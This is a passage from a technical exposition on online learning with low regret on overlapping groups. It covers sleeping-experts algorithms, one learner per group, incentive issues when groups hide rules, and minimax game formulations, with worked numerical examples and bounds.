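| Members seen (T_g) | √(T_g ln N) | Per member | With constants | Per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 46% | 85 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 455 | 4.6% | 846 | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,552 | 0.46% | 8,462 | 0.85% |

The guarantee for the group of 100 is almost useless. If the group's best rule makes 10 mistakes, the learner may make 56 even ignoring constant factors, while a fair coin would average 50. Shortening the lists helps little. Cutting the number of experts from a billion to a thousand lowers the regret bound for a group of 10,000 from 455 to 263. A small group's guarantee becomes useful mainly as more members arrive.

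The bound is better when a group has a very accurate rule. Replacing C by T_g in the proof is wasteful, because C is never more than R + 2L, where L is the total loss of the group's best hypothesis. Writing K for 3(ln N + ln M), Luo and Schapire derive

Reg(g) ≤ √(2LK) + K

With the billion experts above, K is about 72. If the best hypothesis makes 50 mistakes on a group of 10,000, the learner makes at most about 156 more, compared with 846 from the general bound.

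In the example with 1,000 people, there are six experts and K is about 13. "Always yes" is perfect on A, so the learner makes at most 13 expected errors on A's 600 members, whatever order people arrive in. On B, the best rule makes 200 errors and the general bound allows 88 more, for a maximum of 288. A learner that predicts "yes" for everyone makes 400.

Other algorithms have the same rate with different constants. Sun and colleagues analyze MLC-Hedge, which adjusts a separate learning rate for each expert as it runs. Their bound for it is about 2,390 for the group of 10,000, nearly three times the bound for AdaNormalHedge. Both bounds cover the worst case, so they do not show which algorithm makes fewer mistakes on ordinary data. Sun and colleagues also prove that, when learning from a fixed data set, the dependence on the logarithm of the number of groups cannot be improved in general.

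Computation is a more serious limit than the bound. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no attributes and 59,049 groups, 10,000 hypotheses give about 590 million experts. About ten million of them are awake for each person, and the program must compute their weights before predicting. A hospital could probably manage that for each arriving patient. With twenty attributes, about ten billion experts would be awake for each person. The bound would be only about 24% larger, but the program would have to do a thousand times as much work per person.

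### Adding experts midway

New experts can join at any time, because an expert that joins in round 5,000 is equivalent to one that slept through the first 4,999. It starts with R = 0 and C = 0. The learner doesn't need the eventual number of experts as an input, since only the ratios between weights matter. Luo and Schapire show that the bound at any point depends on the number of experts seen so far, so groups that have never appeared don't increase it.

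This is useful when an audit finds that the learner is doing badly on, say, older smokers, and someone proposes a better rule for them. The designer can add the rule as an expert for that group, and from then on the learner will do nearly as well as the rule on the group's members. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes made before the rule was added. The other groups' guarantees barely change. Even doubling the number of experts from one billion to two billion raises their bounds by less than 2%.

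The same device deals with change over time. A hypothesis that was best for a group over five years may have done poorly in the last year, and regret over the whole period would not show this. Luo and Schapire add a fresh copy of every expert in every round, and each copy stays available from then on. The regret against a copy counts only the rounds since it was added, so the learner has low regret on every stretch of time.

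Applying this to experts for pairs of groups and hypotheses gives low regret on each group's members within any period. Adding a new copy of every expert each round takes a lot of computation, but a designer could add copies monthly and get the guarantee for periods that begin at the start of a month. Over five years, this multiplies the number of experts by 60, which raises √(T_g log N) by about 9% if there were a billion experts to begin with.

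### When a group gains by hiding a rule

If groups can propose rules, it matters whether they have reason to be honest. Low group regret already removes most of the reason to leave, which Blum and Lykouris call individual rationality. They also ask for incentive compatibility, which here means that any reduction in a group's total loss from hiding rules from the learner should grow more slowly than the group's size. AdaNormalHedge does not satisfy this condition.

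Their counterexample has a big group B, which is now the whole population, and a small group S, which is half of it. Members of S arrive in odd rounds and everyone else in even rounds. There are three experts. One, f, is always available, f_B belongs to B and f_S belongs to S. Their losses are:

| | f | f_B | f_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of S (odd rounds) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everyone else (even rounds) | 0 | 0.2 | asleep |

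The best plan for B is to use f_S on members of S and f on everyone else, which is what happens if B hides f_B. The learner soon follows f_S on S, because f does very badly there, and loses 0.2 per round in half the rounds. In the other half, only f is awake, and it makes no mistakes. B's total loss is about 0.2 × T/2 = 0.10T.

If B reveals f_B, the learner has a choice in the even rounds, and it chooses badly. The reason is the running regret against f:

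- In odd rounds the learner's loss is close to 0.2 and f's loss is 1, so the regret changes by about −0.8.
- In even rounds the learner's loss is between 0 and 0.2 and f's loss is 0, so the regret rises by at most 0.2.

After t rounds the regret against f is therefore at most about −0.4t + 0.1t = −0.3t. (The published proof has 0.8 and −0.2 here with the signs reversed, but its conclusion is correct.) Once the regret is below −1, f has zero weight. The learner then follows f in at most half of the even rounds, and only if f_B also has zero weight and the learner chooses at random. B's average loss in the even rounds is at least 0.1, which adds up to at least 0.05T. The odd rounds still add 0.10T, so B's total loss is at least 0.15T.

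Applying the formulas from the first round onward gives a worse result for B. The weight of f is zero from the sixth round on, while f_B keeps a positive weight, so the learner follows f_B in every later even round. B's loss is then about 0.20T, twice what it would have been if B had hidden the rule. S's loss is about 0.10T either way, so revealing f_B helps neither B nor S.

The regret guarantee holds in both cases. Without f_B, the best single rule for B is f, with a total loss of 0.5T, and the learner beats it by 0.4T. With f_B, the best single rule has a loss of 0.2T, and the learner only matches it. The guarantee limits how much worse the learner can do than the best rule, but it doesn't preserve an advantage over that rule. Even when no group is acting strategically, adding a rule that is better on average can make the learner's predictions worse, so it is sensible to monitor the actual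 losses after adding one.

Blum and Lykouris trace the problem to each expert having only one weight for all its waking rounds. The losses of f on S lower its weight on everyone else, where it is perfect. They note that the same construction extends to other sleeping-experts algorithms, including Blum and Mansour's. A designer who knew to add "everyone outside S" as a group could fix the problem in this example. The copy of f for that group would have a perfect record, so the learner's loss there would have to be close to zero.

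### One learner per intersection

Blum and Lykouris's general remedy is to run a separate copy of Hedge in each cell of people with identical memberships, using all the rules available in that cell. Hedge with a fixed learning rate does nearly as well as its best expert but can't do much better, so its loss in each cell is close to that of the best available rule. Hiding a rule can't improve the best available rule in any cell, so a group can gain at most a lower-order amount by doing it. In the counterexample, the learner would use f outside S whether or not B revealed f_B, and B's loss would be 0.10T.

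The method needs exponentially many cells, and it also learns slowly. If a group consists of k cells, the regrets in those cells can add up to about √(k T_g log|H|). Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses and ten groups, one of which has 10,000 members. That group can be split into 512 cells, and the bound, ignoring constants, is about 5,950 extra mistakes, compared with about 305 for sleeping experts. Adding a rule midway is also harder, because Blum and Lykouris restart the algorithm when a new rule appears.

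A lower bound by Sun and colleagues for fixed data sets shows that the slow learning is more than a weakness of the analysis. Their example has as many cells as groups, and each group leaves out one cell. One of two rules is slightly better in every cell, but no cell has enough data to identify it. The excess error grows with the square root of the number of groups, although pooling the data across cells would quickly reveal the better rule.

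But pooling isn't always better. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) compares the two approaches for a program that recommends items and sees ratings only for those items. One of its algorithms learns separately in each intersection. The others keep statistics for each group and use those of the person's groups to choose what to recommend. In simulations based on ratings of books and board games, the group-level methods could do better when people in an intersection had tastes close to those of their groups. Learning each intersection separately did better when people in different intersections of the same group preferred different items. The counterexample is an extreme case of this second situation, since B's two halves need different rules.

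Blum and Lykouris left open whether an algorithm can keep group regret low and remove the incentive to hide rules without going through every intersection. No such algorithm seems to have appeared since. Later work has mostly applied the sleeping-experts method to new problems. For example, *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it to assign treatments in trials with overlapping patient groups. The group-level methods of Ling and Ziani avoid the exponential computation but do not address hidden rules.

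In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) solve a related problem, in which experts may misreport their beliefs about yes-or-no events to gain influence over the learner's predictions. Their no-regret algorithms make honest reporting the best strategy for experts who think only one round ahead. But a group that hides a rule wants accurate predictions for its members rather than influence, and in the counterexample it gets them by making sure that one of its own rules has no influence.

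## When the prediction rules cannot be listed: one learner per group

A linear model of medical costs multiplies each of a patient's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. There are infinitely many possible coefficients, so a program can't create a sleeping expert for every pair of a group and a linear model. Even if each coefficient is rounded to one of ten values, 20 features give 10^20 models, and 100 groups bring the number of experts to 10^22. The regret bound √(T_g log N) would still be only about 710 for a group of 10,000 members, but no computer can keep records for that many experts.

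Finding the best linear model for a given dataset is still easy, because regression doesn't examine the models one by one. Acharya and colleagues use this. They keep sleeping experts for the groups but leave the choice of hypothesis to an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

### The algorithm

1. Give each group its own learner, which is any no-regret algorithm for H. Count the whole population as one of the groups, because low regret on overlapping groups doesn't guarantee low regret overall.
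2. When a person arrives, look up their groups. Each of those groups' learners recommends a prediction, and the other learners sleep.
3. AdaNormalHedge treats the learners as sleeping experts. It gives each awake learner a probability, and the program draws one and issues its recommendation.
4. Once the outcome is known, AdaNormalHedge updates its record of every awake learner. Each awake learner also updates itself on the person's features and outcome, even if the program followed a different one.

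In the earlier example with groups A and B, each group's own learner worked well until the two disagreed about a shared member. Here AdaNormalHedge learns from their records which one to follow. It tracks one expert per group, however large H is.

### Why the two regrets add up

Suppose g's learner has regret of at most α_g against H over the T_g rounds in which a member of g arrives. Let L be the program's expected total loss on g, L_g the expected total loss of g's learner on the same people, and L* the loss of the best hypothesis for g. Then

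L − L* = (L − L_g) + (L_g − L*)

The first difference is the regret of AdaNormalHedge against one sleeping expert, so it is of order √(T_g log|G|). This expert is an algorithm whose prediction rule changes as it learns, but the bound still applies because it assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1. If the learners randomize, the bound holds for every outcome of their random draws, and so also on average.

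The second difference is at most α_g by assumption. The program may have ignored g's learner in many of these rounds, but the learner still saw every member of g and every outcome, and its guarantee holds for any sequence. Updating a learner only when the program follows it would break this step, because the guarantee would then cover only those rounds. Adding the two differences gives

Reg(g) ≤ α_g + O(√(T_g log|G|))

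### Online linear regression

For squared error, Acharya and colleagues use a regression algorithm that Vovk and, independently, Azoury and Warmuth published in 2001. When a member of g with features x_t arrives, the group's learner computes the coefficients

θ_t = (I + Σ x_s x_sᵀ)⁻¹ Σ y_s x_s

and predicts the product ⟨θ_t, x_t⟩. Here I is the identity matrix, and both sums run over the members of g seen so far. The first sum also includes the current person, whose outcome is still unknown. Without that extra term, this would be ordinary ridge regression. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for everyone and the first three outcomes were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Ridge regression predicts 1.2/4 = 0.30 for the fourth person, and this algorithm predicts 1.2/5 = 0.24. The extra term pulls predictions toward zero, most strongly for people with unusual features.

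Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, give the algorithm's regret bound, which is optimal up to constants. If features and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the regret against any linear model θ is at most d ln(1 + T_g) + ‖θ‖². In this bound d is the number of features, not a VC dimension, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The group regret against θ is therefore of order

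d ln(1 + T_g) + √(T_g ln|G|) + ‖θ‖²

The last term is usually small. For example, twenty coefficients of 0.2 contribute 0.8. The table compares the other two terms for 20 features, 100 groups and a million rounds. Its last column uses the explicit constants of Luo and Schapire.

| Members seen (T_g) | Group's learner: 20 ln(1 + T_g) | AdaNormalHedge: √(T_g ln 100) | AdaNormalHedge, with constants |
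|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 21 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 215 | 482 |
| 1,000,000 | 276 | 2,146 | 4,822 |

Most of the bound comes from the group's own learner in the small group, and from choosing among the learners in large groups. With constants included, the two terms are equal at about 750 members. The bound is useless for the small group, since predicting 0.5 for all 100 members would give a total loss of at most 25. Twenty coefficients are too many to learn from 100 people, and having fewer groups would not change that.

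Squared error doesn't require the square-root term. *Locally-Adaptive Nonparametric Online Learning* (2020) gives a sleeping-experts version of exponential weights for "exp-concave" losses, which include squared error between 0 and 1. The program predicts the weighted average of the awake learners' recommendations. It then multiplies each awake learner's weight by e^(−loss/2) and rescales the awake weights to keep their total unchanged. Exp-concavity means that the weighted average of these factors is at most e^(−loss/2) for the program's own loss. Rescaling divides by that average, so each awake learner's weight is multiplied overall by at least e^(r/2), where r is the program's loss minus the learner's. A learner that starts with weight 1/|G| therefore ends with at least e^(R/2)/|G|, where R is the program's total regret against it. No weight can exceed 1, so R is at most 2 ln|G|.

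With 100 groups, that is about 9 for a group of any size. The bound for the group of a million falls from about 5,100 to about 290, and nearly all of the 290 comes from the regression itself. So this seems the better way to combine learners for regression, at least in the worst case. It doesn't carry over to counting mistakes, where even the ordinary experts problem has a lower bound of order √T.

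It also makes a small group easier to protect. The designer can add an expert that repeats the whole-population learner's predictions only for members of that group. Even if every group gets such an expert, the program's total squared error on a group will exceed the whole-population learner's by at most 2 ln 200, or about 11. For a group of 100 people, this is a much better guarantee than the 92 in the table.

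All these bounds compare the program with one linear model for the whole period. Jacobsen and Cutkosky point out that the regression algorithm reacts slowly if the outcomes change halfway through, because it gives old and new data equal weight. Their version gradually discounts old data and learns how fast to do so. A designer can use it as the learner for each group without changing the rest of the method. The guarantee then also covers linear models that change over time, with regret that depends on how much they change.

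### Classification and shortest paths

For yes-or-no predictions, each group's learner can be the algorithm that Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning*, built on an optimization oracle. It is a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round, the learner adds a few invented people with random losses to the past data, asks the oracle for the best-fitting rule, and uses that rule. The noise keeps the choice from depending too heavily on any one past outcome. The algorithm has guarantees in two settings:

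- **Small separator set.** There is a known list of s feature profiles such that any two different rules disagree on at least one of them. The learner's regret is of order s^(3/4) √(T_g log|H|).
- **Profiles known in advance.** The learner knows a list of s profiles that includes everyone who will arrive, but not their order or how often each will appear. The regret is of order s^(1/4) √(T_g log|H|).

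In both cases Acharya and colleagues add √(T_g log|G|) for the choice among learners. A separator set can be much smaller than the class of rules. For example, each rule might flag patients who have at least one symptom on its list. With 30 possible symptoms there are about a billion such rules, but 30 patient profiles, each with exactly one symptom, are enough to separate them. If two rules differ, some symptom is on only one of their lists, and the rules disagree about a patient who has only that symptom.

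The bound is weak even here. Leaving out constants, s^(3/4) √(T_g log|H|) allows about 58,000 extra mistakes on a group of a million, or six per hundred members. On a group of 10,000 it allows about 5,800, more than the 5,000 mistakes expected from tossing a coin. A program that could list all billion rules would have a bound about 13 times smaller. In the other setting, if every member of the group has a different profile, s equals T_g and the regret grows like T_g^(3/4). Some extra assumption is necessary, however. Syrgkanis and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is not always enough for low regret when the profiles are unknown.

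In shortest-path problems, the program picks a route and then learns the travel time on every street. A grid of 20 by 20 city blocks has about 138 billion direct routes between opposite corners, but a standard algorithm quickly finds the fastest one once the travel times are known. Kalai and Vempala's version of follow-the-perturbed-leader uses such an algorithm as its oracle. The groups are sets of rounds, such as rush hours and rainy days, and each group has its own copy of Kalai and Vempala's algorithm. Acharya and colleagues obtain a regret of order √(T_g C A d) + √(T_g log|G|) on each group, where d is the number of streets, A is the largest number of streets on which two routes differ, and C is the largest possible sum of all the streets' travel times in a round.

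### What it costs and where it stops

The running time per round is the sum of the learners' running times, plus the time to choose among them, so it grows linearly with the number of groups. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,049 groups and each person belongs to 1,024 of them, so 1,024 learners are awake for each person. Updating a regression with 20 features takes a small multiple of 20² = 400 multiplications, so each person takes roughly a million, which is trivial for a modern computer. By comparison, listing every pair of a group and a hypothesis required about ten million experts per person, even with only 10,000 hypotheses.

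The method is no longer practical with twenty attributes, because each person activates over a million learners, and keeping a 20-by-20 matrix for each of the 3.5 billion groups would mean storing more than a trillion numbers.

The number of groups each person belongs to can matter more than the total number of groups. Okoroafor proves this for learning from a fixed data set, assuming that everyone belongs to at most k groups and that a program can list each person's groups. An oracle for H alone is then enough, even if there are infinitely many groups. The learner calls the oracle at most 2k/ε times for an error of ε, and the data required grows with log k. This result doesn't help with a family such as all small decision trees, where each person belongs to a huge number of groups.

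The other limit is that H must have a no-regret learner. Acharya and colleagues note that no efficient ones are known for classes much richer than linear models. But half of the proof holds for any learners. If a hospital trained a separate neural network for each group and combined them with AdaNormalHedge, the program would do nearly as well on every group as that group's own network. There would be no proof, however, that each network came close to the best one in hindsight.

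### Why not use multicalibration?

The earlier link between multicalibration and low group regret also exists for squared error. The regret of predictions p_t on group g against a rule h is at most

2 Σ g(x_t) (h(x_t) − p_t) (y_t − p_t)

A program that keeps this sum small for every g and h therefore has low group regret. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that achieves multicalibration for any class of functions that has a no-regret learner for squared error. The algorithm runs a separate copy of that learner for each value it might predict.

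The difficulty is still finding a no-regret learner for products of groups and linear functions. The product g(x)h(x) equals h(x) inside the group and zero outside. If g is "over 50" and h is a linear function of age, the product jumps at 50. A linear function has no jumps, so the guarantee for linear regression doesn't apply.

This obstacle is smaller when a program can list the groups. The program can run one regression per group, have each predict zero outside its group, and combine them with exponential weights. By the argument above, the result has low regret against every product. But this is already one learner per group with a way of combining them, and adding multicalibration weakens the guarantee. For linear functions, Garg and colleagues prove a regret per round of order T^(−1/8), compared with T^(−1/2) for an ordinary √T bound. After a million rounds, those are about 0.18 and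 0.001. In return, the same predictions work for a wide range of convex losses, which may justify the weaker guarantee if users have different loss functions.

*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) largely removes the problem with the rate. It measures multicalibration by sums like the one above. Its algorithm takes any no-regret learner for the class of tests and keeps the largest sum below that learner's regret, so a learner with √T regret gives √T group regret, up to a factor of 2. But the tests still pair every group with every linear function, and the obvious way to build a learner for them is again to run one learner per group.

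## The guarantee as a game between a group player and a hypothesis player

Sleeping experts and one learner per group both keep a record for every group, which is impossible when the family of groups is too large to list. Algorithms for such families treat group regret as a game between two parts of the program. The group player looks for pairs of a group and a rival hypothesis that would have beaten the program's predictions on that group. The hypothesis player makes the predictions after seeing which pairs the group player has chosen. People and outcomes still arrive from outside the program, in any order. The general framework comes from Lee and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues adapted it to large families of groups.

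### The payoff of a pair

In round t, the pair (g, h) has the payoff

u_t(g, h) = g(x_t) (ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − ℓ(h(x_t), y_t))

The payoff is zero if the person is outside g. Otherwise, it is positive if h would have had a smaller loss than the learner and negative if h would have had a larger one. Adding up the payoffs for the pair (g, h) over all rounds gives the learner's regret on g against h, so the largest total over all pairs is the largest group regret.

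In the earlier example with 1,000 people, suppose the learner predicts "yes" for everyone. The totals are:

| Pair | Only in A (400, yes) | Only in B (400, no) | In both (200, yes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, always yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, always no) | −400 | 0 | −200 | −600 |
| (B, always yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (B, always no) | 0 | 400 | −200 | 200 |

The largest total is the regret of 200 on B. To keep every total low, the two players do the following in each round:

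1. The group player uses the past rounds to choose a probability distribution q_t over pairs.
2. The person's features x_t arrive. The hypothesis player looks at q_t and x_t and chooses a probability for each possible prediction, so that the expected payoff of a pair drawn from q_t is at most zero whatever the outcome.
3. The learner draws its prediction from these probabilities, and the outcome comes to light.
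4. The group player works out the payoff of every pair and updates its record.

In step 4, the group player can use the learner's expected loss instead of the loss of the sampled prediction. The payoffs below use the expected loss.

### Why group regret is at most the group player's regret

Let U_t be the expected payoff of a pair drawn from q_t. For any pair (g, h),

Σ u_t(g, h) = Σ (u_t(g, h) − U_t) + Σ U_t

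The left side is the learner's expected regret on g against h. The first sum on the right is how much more the group player would have earned by choosing (g, h) in every round. If the group player runs a no-regret algorithm, that sum is at most the algorithm's regret bound R(T). The hypothesis player keeps every U_t at or below zero, so the second sum is at most zero. The learner's expected regret is therefore at most R(T) on every group.

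When a program can list all N = |G||H| pairs, the group player can be Hedge. Let S_t(g, h) be a pair's total payoff after t rounds. Hedge chooses each pair with probability proportional to exp(η S_{t−1}(g, h)), where η is between 0 and 1. Let Φ_t be the sum of exp(η S_t(g, h)) over all pairs, which starts at N. Since e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² whenever z is between −1 and 1,

Φ_t ≤ Φ_{t−1} (1 + η U_t + η²) ≤ Φ_{t−1} (1 + η²)

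After T rounds the sum is at most N e^(η²T). No single term can exceed the sum, so every pair's total S satisfies ηS ≤ ln N + η²T. Dividing by η and setting η = √((ln N)/T), which requires T to be at least ln N, gives

Reg(g) ≤ 2√(T ln(|G||H|)) for every group g

With four pairs and 1,000 people, the bound is about 74, which rules out the regret of 200 in the table. Lee and colleagues have a factor of 4 instead of 2 because their theorem also covers games in which the hypothesis player can't always push the payoff down to zero. In their version, the group player uses the losses of the predictions actually drawn, and the actual regret is then at most 8√(T ln(|G||H|/δ)) on every group with probability at least 1 − δ.

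The group player can't simply pick the pair with the largest total so far. Suppose everyone is in one group and H contains only "always yes" and "always no". The hypothesis player could copy the chosen pair's prediction, which makes the expected payoff zero. But the learner would then be deterministic, so an adversary could make it wrong in every round. Its regret would be at least T/2, all of it due to the group player, since the hypothesis player kept the expected payoff at zero.

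If the hypothesis player's answer is imperfect but keeps the expected payoff below some small ε, the regret bound rises by at most εT. Methods for larger families rely on this tolerance because they use only an approximation of q_t.

### Why a good answer always exists

Step 2 requires one choice of probabilities to work for every possible outcome. Lee and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that such a choice exists. Fix the distribution q and the person x. If the learner predicts y′ and the outcome is y, the expected payoff is

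V(y′, y) = Σ q(g, h) g(x) (ℓ(y′, y) − ℓ(h(x), y))

where the sum runs over all pairs. Let the learner choose a distribution p over predictions, and imagine an opponent who chooses a distribution γ over outcomes. The expected payoff V(p, γ) is linear in p and linear in γ, so von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of the choices doesn't matter:

min over p of max over γ of V(p, γ) = max over γ of min over p of V(p, γ)

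On the right side, the learner knows γ before predicting, so it can choose the label with the smallest expected loss under γ. This label can't do worse than h(x) for any hypothesis h, because the learner could have chosen h(x) instead. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, whichever group it involves, so the right side is at most zero, and the left side must be too. Some p therefore keeps the expected payoff at or below zero for every outcome, even though the learner doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

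The proof averages over pairs because the learner can't always keep every pair's payoff at or below zero in a single round. For example, with the pairs (everyone, yes) and (everyone, no), the learner could do this if it knew the outcome. But if it must first predict yes with some probability p, the first pair earns 1 − p when the outcome is yes, and the second earns p when the outcome is no. One of these is at least 1/2. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to the larger of the two payoffs, because the maximum isn't linear in γ. Weighting the pairs by q combines their payoffs into one that is linear, and the group player's updates keep any pair's total from rising far above zero over many rounds.

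The argument also shows why the average of false positive and false negative rates can't be kept low on overlapping groups, as Blum and Lykouris proved. In their example, a false positive in the overlap adds 1/10 to A's loss and a false negative adds 1/90, with the amounts reversed for B. Suppose each outcome has probability 1/2, and q puts half its weight on (A, negative) and half on (B, positive). If the learner predicts positive, A's expected loss is (1/10 − 1/90)/2 = 4/90 higher than its rival's, and B's equals its rival's, so the expected payoff is 2/90. Predicting negative gives the same payoff with the groups swapped. Knowing the outcome's distribution doesn't help, because no single label is best for both groups.

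### Two ways to compute the answer

The minimax theorem doesn't show how to find the probabilities. For yes-or-no predictions, Deng and colleagues solve a linear program whose two variables are the probability p of predicting yes and a number λ that bounds the payoff.

Minimize λ subject to
p V(yes, yes) + (1 − p) V(no, yes) ≤ λ
p V(yes, no) + (1 − p) V(no, no) ≤ λ
0 ≤ p ≤ 1

Each of the first two constraints covers one outcome. The existence proof shows that the smallest λ is at most zero. The program's size does not grow with the number of groups or hypotheses, but computing the four values of V requires averaging over the pairs in q.

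The other method is a vote, which Okoroafor uses. The learner draws a pair from q, restricted to pairs whose group contains the person, and copies that pair's prediction. To see why this works, let W be the total weight of those pairs. For an outcome y, the learner's expected loss is

(1/W) Σ q(g, h) g(x) ℓ(h(x), y)

The expected payoff is W times the learner's expected loss, minus Σ q(g, h) g(x) ℓ(h(x), y). The two terms are equal, so the expected payoff is zero for every outcome and every loss function. If W is zero, every pair with positive weight has a payoff of zero, so the learner can make any prediction.

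Suppose q puts weight 0.7 on (A, yes) and 0.3 on (B, no), and the person belongs to both groups. The vote predicts yes with probability 0.7. Counting mistakes gives:

| Outcome | Learner's expected loss | Payoff of (A, yes) | Payoff of (B, no) | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 |
| No | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 |

The linear program gives the same answer. Its constraints become 0.7 − p ≤ λ and p − 0.7 ≤ λ, so the best choice is p = 0.7 with λ = 0. When the loss counts mistakes, the two methods agree whenever some pair in q has a group containing the person. Always following the heavier pair instead of randomizing would give an expected payoff of 0.3 if the outcome were no. If the person belonged only to B, the vote would predict no with certainty, because (A, yes) would be left out.

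With squared error, the learner can do better than the vote by predicting the weighted average of the recommendations. In the same example, with yes as 1 and no as 0, that prediction is 0.7. If the outcome is 1, the learner's loss is 0.09 and the pairs' average loss is 0.3. If the outcome is 0, the losses are 0.49 and 0.7. The expected payoff is −0.21 in either case. In general it is −W times the variance of the recommendations, so disagreement among them lowers the learner's regret.

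### Sleeping experts as a group player

The sleeping-experts method is an instance of this game. Each expert is a pair (g, h), and its payoff in a round is the change in the learner's sleeping regret against it. AdaNormalHedge's weights, scaled to sum to one, are the group player's distribution. The learner votes by following the awake experts in proportion to their weights. This makes U_t zero, which is the step in Luo and Schapire's proof where the weighted differences cancel.

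One learner per group also fits, with each group's own learner as its only rival.

Lee and colleagues show that ordinary Hedge is the special case in which the only group is the whole population. Every pair's total then contains the learner's total loss, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. Each hypothesis therefore has a weight proportional to exp(−η × the hypothesis's total loss), and the vote follows a hypothesis drawn with these probabilities. With several groups, the learner's loss no longer cancels. The weight of (g, h) is proportional to exp(η × (the learner's loss on g − h's loss on g)), so hypotheses paired with a group on which the learner has done badly count for more when it predicts for people who belong to several groups.

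Separating the two players lets us replace one without changing the proof. For example, a group player that uses an optimization oracle can replace one that keeps a list of weights, and the vote works as before.

### Why Hedge gives √T and how to get √T_g

The bound 2√(T ln N) doesn't shrink with the size of the group because there is a single learning rate η, which is about 0.0046 with a million people and a billion pairs. If a rule beats the learner by a full mistake on all 100 members of a small group, its weight grows only by a factor of e^0.46, or about 1.6. The rule would need a total payoff of about 4,550 for its weight to grow a billionfold.

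Raising η for everyone doesn't help. The bound for any η is (ln N)/η + ηT, and the rate suited to a group of 100 is about 0.46, which makes ηT about 460,000. The ηT term arises because Φ may grow by a factor of 1 + η² in every round, even when no member of the small group arrives.

But a pair's payoff is zero in those rounds. Deng and colleagues point out that if the group player's regret depends on the size of the payoffs instead of the number of rounds, T_g replaces T automatically. One way to achieve this is to give each group its own rate η_g of at most 1/2. Let S be a pair's total payoff so far and Q the sum of its squared payoffs, which is at most T_g. The group player chooses the pair with probability proportional to

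η_g exp(η_g S − η_g² Q)

Now follow the sum of exp(η_g S − η_g² Q) over all pairs, which again starts at N. Since exp(z − z²) ≤ 1 + z for z of at least −1/2, a pair's term grows in each round by at most the displayed weight times its payoff u_t(g, h). Adding these over all pairs gives a positive multiple of U_t, which the hypothesis player keeps at or below zero. So the sum never exceeds N, and neither does any single term. Taking logarithms,

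Reg(g) ≤ (ln N)/η_g + η_g T_g

With η_g = √((ln N)/T_g), the bound is 2√(T_g ln N), as long as the group is large enough that η_g ≤ 1/2. The bound depends on T_g because the term −η_g² Q accumulates for each pair only in rounds when a member of its group arrives.

T_g is unknown in advance, but the program can include several copies of every pair, with learning rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For a million people and a billion pairs, eight copies are enough, and they raise ln N only from 20.7 to 22.8. The regret is then at most about 96 on a group of 100 and 990 on a group of 10,000. AdaNormalHedge has slightly lower bounds and doesn't need the copies.

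### Other guarantees from the same argument

Lee and colleagues apply the minimax argument beyond group regret, to any problem where a learner has to keep many running totals low, the payoffs are suitably linear, and the learner would have a good reply if it knew the outcome's distribution.

Multicalibration is one such case. The learner divides the range of predictions into n intervals and keeps two totals for each group and interval. One is the sum of the outcomes minus the predictions, and the other is its negative. If the learner knew the probability of a yes, it would predict that probability, and the expected change in every total would be zero. Apart from a small error because the learner has to round its predictions to a fine grid, the calibration error for each group and interval is at most 4√(T ln(2|G|n)). This requirement is weaker than the one with the T^(2/3) lower bound, which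 concerns the sum of the errors over all predicted values.

The framework also covers groups that depend on the prediction. A lender may want low regret among the applicants it rejects, assuming for now that it learns whether they would have repaid. The vote can't handle this, since it has to know a person's groups before predicting. Suppose q puts weight a on (approved, reject) and b on (rejected, approve), and the lender approves with probability p. The expected payoff is

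(pa − (1 − p)b) × (ℓ(approve, y) − ℓ(reject, y))

This is zero for either outcome if p = b/(a + b). With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the lender should approve with probability 0.3. The heavier pair is evidence that too many approvals were mistakes, so the probabilities shift toward rejection. With more labels, Lee and colleagues find the probabilities by solving a set of linear inequalities, one for each label.

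### Which player learns and which responds

In the online game, only the group player learns, and the hypothesis player responds to the group player's record. Other arrangements are possible with a fixed data set, and Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) compare three of them in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, mainly for multicalibration. They call the group player the adversary. For multicalibration, the adversary picks a group, an interval of predictions and a direction of error.

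| Learner | Adversary | What comes out | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the adversary | No-regret algorithm | Predictions with a low total error on any sequence | Online prediction |
| No-regret algorithm | No-regret algorithm | A random choice among all rounds' predictors | Fixed data, using as few examples as possible |
| No-regret algorithm | Finds the worst violation in each round | At least one round whose predictor is good | Fixed data, when the predictor must be deterministic |

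The last arrangement works because the adversary always finds nearly the worst violation. If every round's predictor had a large violation, the learner's average loss would also be large, contradicting its no-regret guarantee. At least one predictor therefore has no large violation, and the program tests them all on fresh data to find a good one. Searching repeatedly for the worst violation takes more data than a no-regret update.

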